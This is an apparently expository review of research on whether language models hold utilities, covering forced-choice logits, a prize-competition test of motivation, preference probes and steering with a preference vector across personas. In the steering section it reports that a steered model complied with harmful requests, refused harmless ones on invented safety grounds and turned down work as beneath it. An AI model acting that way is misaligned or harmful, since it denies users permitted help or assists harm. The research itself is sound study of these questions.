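When a model is forced to choose between "A" and "B", its choice depends on the scores, or logits, it gives to each. If these are 3.1 and 1.9, the probability of "A" is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or 0.77. If the question is whether it is raining and "A" means yes, a researcher might call 0.77 a credence. If the question is which outcome the model prefers, the researcher could instead treat the difference of 1.2 between the logits as a difference in utility. The logits are the same in both cases, and only the question suggests how to interpret them.

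Huang and Yuan (2023) make a general argument of this kind in *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks*. Converting logits into probabilities never changes their order, so a program that always outputs the top-scoring token behaves the same whether the scores are log-probabilities (apart from a constant) or an *ordinal utility*, in which only the ranking matters.

They favour the utility reading because the probabilities of translation networks can be poor guides to good translations. They trained a small network to translate English into German and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Taking the top token at each step scored 25.6, drawing tokens according to their probabilities scored 5.4, and a wide search for the most probable whole translation scored 8.6. The network also gave an empty translation a probability of about 1 in 10,000, far higher than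 it gave typical human translations. Any one human translation can have a low probability because a sentence has many good translations, but an empty translation should almost never occur.

Huang and Yuan also derive a different set of probabilities from the same kind of scores:

$$d_i \propto p_i\left(1 + q_i - \sum_j p_j q_j\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its usual probability. Negative results become zero, and the rest are rescaled to add up to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the usual probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the new ones are 0.90, 0.10 and 0. With a closely related training method, sampling from the new probabilities raised the BLEU score to 20.0. However, 2,614 of 2,737 human translations had a new probability of zero, so the new probabilities are a poor estimate of what a translator might write.

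The utility in this argument is a ranking of tokens to output. A network that learned to imitate translators can have such a ranking without favouring any state of the world. The duality is therefore not evidence that a network has utilities, but it does show why a score for "A" cannot by itself distinguish a preference from a tendency to answer "A". Swapping the options cancels the effect of a preference for the letter, but not of a tendency to name a particular outcome when asked, and the answer reading requires only that tendency.

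### Outcomes that do not motivate

If a model has a utility for an outcome, that utility should affect more than its answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated the forced-choice method on policies and on saving the lives of animals and of people of different religions and nationalities. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, so this part of the earlier work replicated well.

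They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low in that model's fitted utilities. A panel of language models compared the two entries without seeing the prize. The entry written for the high-utility outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. A larger gap in utility did not change this rate, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not raise it.

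The models could have done better work, since urging them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time. When the prize went to a harmful cause, their entry beat one written with no prize only 40.5 per cent of the time.

These results count against the view that the fitted utilities are the models' own in a sense that includes motivation. They fit the other two readings, since neither an estimate of someone's preferences nor a tendency to name an option has to produce effort. But the models may not have believed the offer, and the value of effort depends on their credence that the sponsor will pay. Suppose a prize has utility 100 and extra effort raises the chance of winning by 0.2. The effort is worth 20 to a model that is certain the sponsor will pay, but only 0.2 to a model with credence 0.01. The effect of harmful prizes shows that the models did not ignore the prompt's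 description of the prize, though training to avoid harmful requests could produce that effect without any belief that the sponsor would pay.

Utilities might also guide some kinds of behaviour and not others. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Yamin and colleagues treat preferences as trade-offs within a task, which avoids assuming that one set of utilities applies everywhere.

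### Human preferences in a model's activations

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows that activations can contain information about preferences that nobody would attribute to the model. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin gave it conversations with two alternative final replies, one of which a person had preferred, and recorded its activations for each version without requiring it to choose between them.

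A linear probe picked the person's preferred reply in 61.5 per cent of new pairs, and a small nonlinear network did so in 64.9 per cent. Simple rules, such as picking the longer reply, reached at most 52.9 per cent. The activations therefore contain some information about what people like, but the experiment gives no reason to call it the model's utility. A probe trained on a model's own choices has the same problem, because if those choices resemble human ones, the probe could succeed by reading the model's estimate of what people prefer.

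Kirin withdrew the accuracies of 95.2 and 84.5 per cent reported in an earlier version of the study. The 95.2 per cent figure came from a test in which the preferred reply always appeared first. In a rerun, accuracy was 94.9 per cent with that order and 19.2 per cent with the reverse order, because the trained evaluator usually favoured whichever reply came first. The 84.5 per cent figure came from testing a probe on mirror images of its training examples.

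Kirin also asked whether the model represents preference as a property of each reply or only as a comparison between the two. A linear probe cannot settle this, because its score for the difference between two sets of activations equals the difference between their separate scores. A nonlinear network that read both replies together did 0.7 percentage points better than one that scored them separately, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, which left the question open. The question matters for utilities because they belong to single options. A probe that gives each option one number will always produce a ranking without cycles, even if the model's choices contain them, so the evidence of Mazeika and colleagues that cycles are rare has to come from the choices rather than the probe.

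### A preference direction in two models

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used tasks instead of outcomes. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose which to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task. The probe's weights define a direction in the activations, which they call the preference vector.

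They distinguish an *evaluative representation*, which represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context, from a descriptive one. "Good" evaluates an ice cream, for example, while "cold" describes it. They expect an evaluative representation to predict preferences, to change when the model's evaluation changes, and to affect its choices.

| Result | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
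|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| The same for topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Gap between true and false statements, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| Harmful responses score above benign ones under an evil persona | yes | no, but the gap narrows |
| Largest reported change in choice probability from steering | about 0.98 | 0.17 |

A comparison probe trained on a separate text-embedding model predicted the utilities less well, so the original probe was probably using more than a task's topic and wording.

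The probe also gave higher scores to true statements than to false ones, though it was trained only on choices between tasks. Keeling and Street warned of the reverse problem, that a probe for truth might be detecting desires. However, the probe does not seem to measure credence. When the prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the gap between the scores for true and false statements went from 1.9 to −1.84, and an instruction to lie should not change what a model believes. The original gap would appear if the assistant preferred to say true things, but also if it were merely more likely to say them.

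To test whether the probe's score changes when the model's evaluation does, Gilg and colleagues wrote harmful and benign responses on the same topics and read the probe at the end of each. By default, Gemma's average score was 4.52 lower for the harmful responses than for the benign ones. Under a prompt describing a cruel character called Damien Kross, it was 1.15 higher. In the comparison probe, the harmful responses scored lower in both cases, by 3.23 by default and by 1.01 under the Kross prompt. The direction therefore does not measure harmfulness as such, or what people in general prefer. But the reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the response was already in the text.

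Smaller changes had similar effects in both models. Telling a model that it adored or hated cheese changed both the probe's scores for tasks about cheese and the model's choices, and these changes had a correlation of about 0.95. In another test, changing one sentence in a ten-sentence biography put the matching task first among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

These changes could still reflect how likely the model is to produce a response, since the cruel character is more likely to write something harmful. A separate test makes this less plausible: Gemma, given the same character prompt, carried out none of a set of harmful requests, though the probe had favoured harmful responses under that prompt. The two tests used different requests, so comparing the probe's scores directly with the probability of each response would be better evidence.

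### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues then *steered* Gemma by adding a multiple of the preference vector to its activations at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest steering against it to about 0.99 with the strongest steering towards it. Steering with a random vector of the same size had no effect.

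This result shows that the direction influences choice in Gemma, which Kirin's results leave open for Ouro. It does not rule out the answer reading, because increasing a tendency to do a task would also make the model choose it. Steering the whole prompt raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. But the direction is not simply a tendency to comply. Under strong positive steering, the model sometimes turned down work as beneath it, and under strong negative steering it refused harmless requests on invented safety grounds.

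Gemma can also choose without this direction. When the researchers removed it from the activations, 98 to 99 per cent of choices stayed the same, compared with 75 to 96 per cent when they removed a random direction. They suggest that the model spreads the calculation over many directions. So a researcher can influence Gemma's choices through the preference vector, but cannot treat it as the only place where Gemma stores its utilities.

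In Qwen, the probe predicted utilities even more accurately, but steering hardly worked, including at much greater strengths. That pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, and other ways of steering might succeed, so it is still unclear whether Qwen uses the direction.

### One direction, many personas

Smolin and Wilder's question of whether a belief belongs to a model or to a persona also arises for utilities. Gilg and colleagues compared Gemma's default assistant with six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. A probe that predicted only what the assistant would choose should do no better than that on the evil persona, but the probe trained on the assistant reached 0.243. In all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona, the probe's correlation was higher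 than the correlation between the two personas' utilities.

The probes also carried over preferences from their training. When probes trained on one non-default persona were applied to another, their readings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and only 0.43 with the active persona's. Someone who took such a reading as the active persona's utility would often be describing the training persona instead.

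Steering with the assistant's vector worked for every persona, moving the probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. Steering could make the evil persona choose a benign task against the persona prompt, so the vector does not simply increase obedience to that prompt.

The sharing may not extend to every persona trained into a model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the ordinary model predicted the preferences of 11 retrained characters better than the similarity of their utilities would suggest. But when Gilg and colleagues retrained Qwen to be a sadist, probes barely transferred between the sadist and the default assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05.

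If "the model's own utility" means one set of preferences underlying all the personas, these experiments don't support its existence. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common pull towards the assistant's preferences and found that the assistant had no special status. If the phrase means the preferences of whichever persona is active, the Gemma results fit well. They fit almost as well with the explanation that the model estimates what that persona would prefer and acts on the estimate.

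A researcher could separate these possibilities by telling the default assistant about Damien Kross in the third person and letting it choose for itself. The benign task should still score higher if the direction represents the assistant's own utility, but the harmful one should if it represents the preferences of whoever the text describes. A researcher could also run Zhou and Ackerman's competition while steering only the description of the prize. If making the prize more attractive this way led to a better essay, the direction would affect how hard the model works for an outcome as well as which option it picks.
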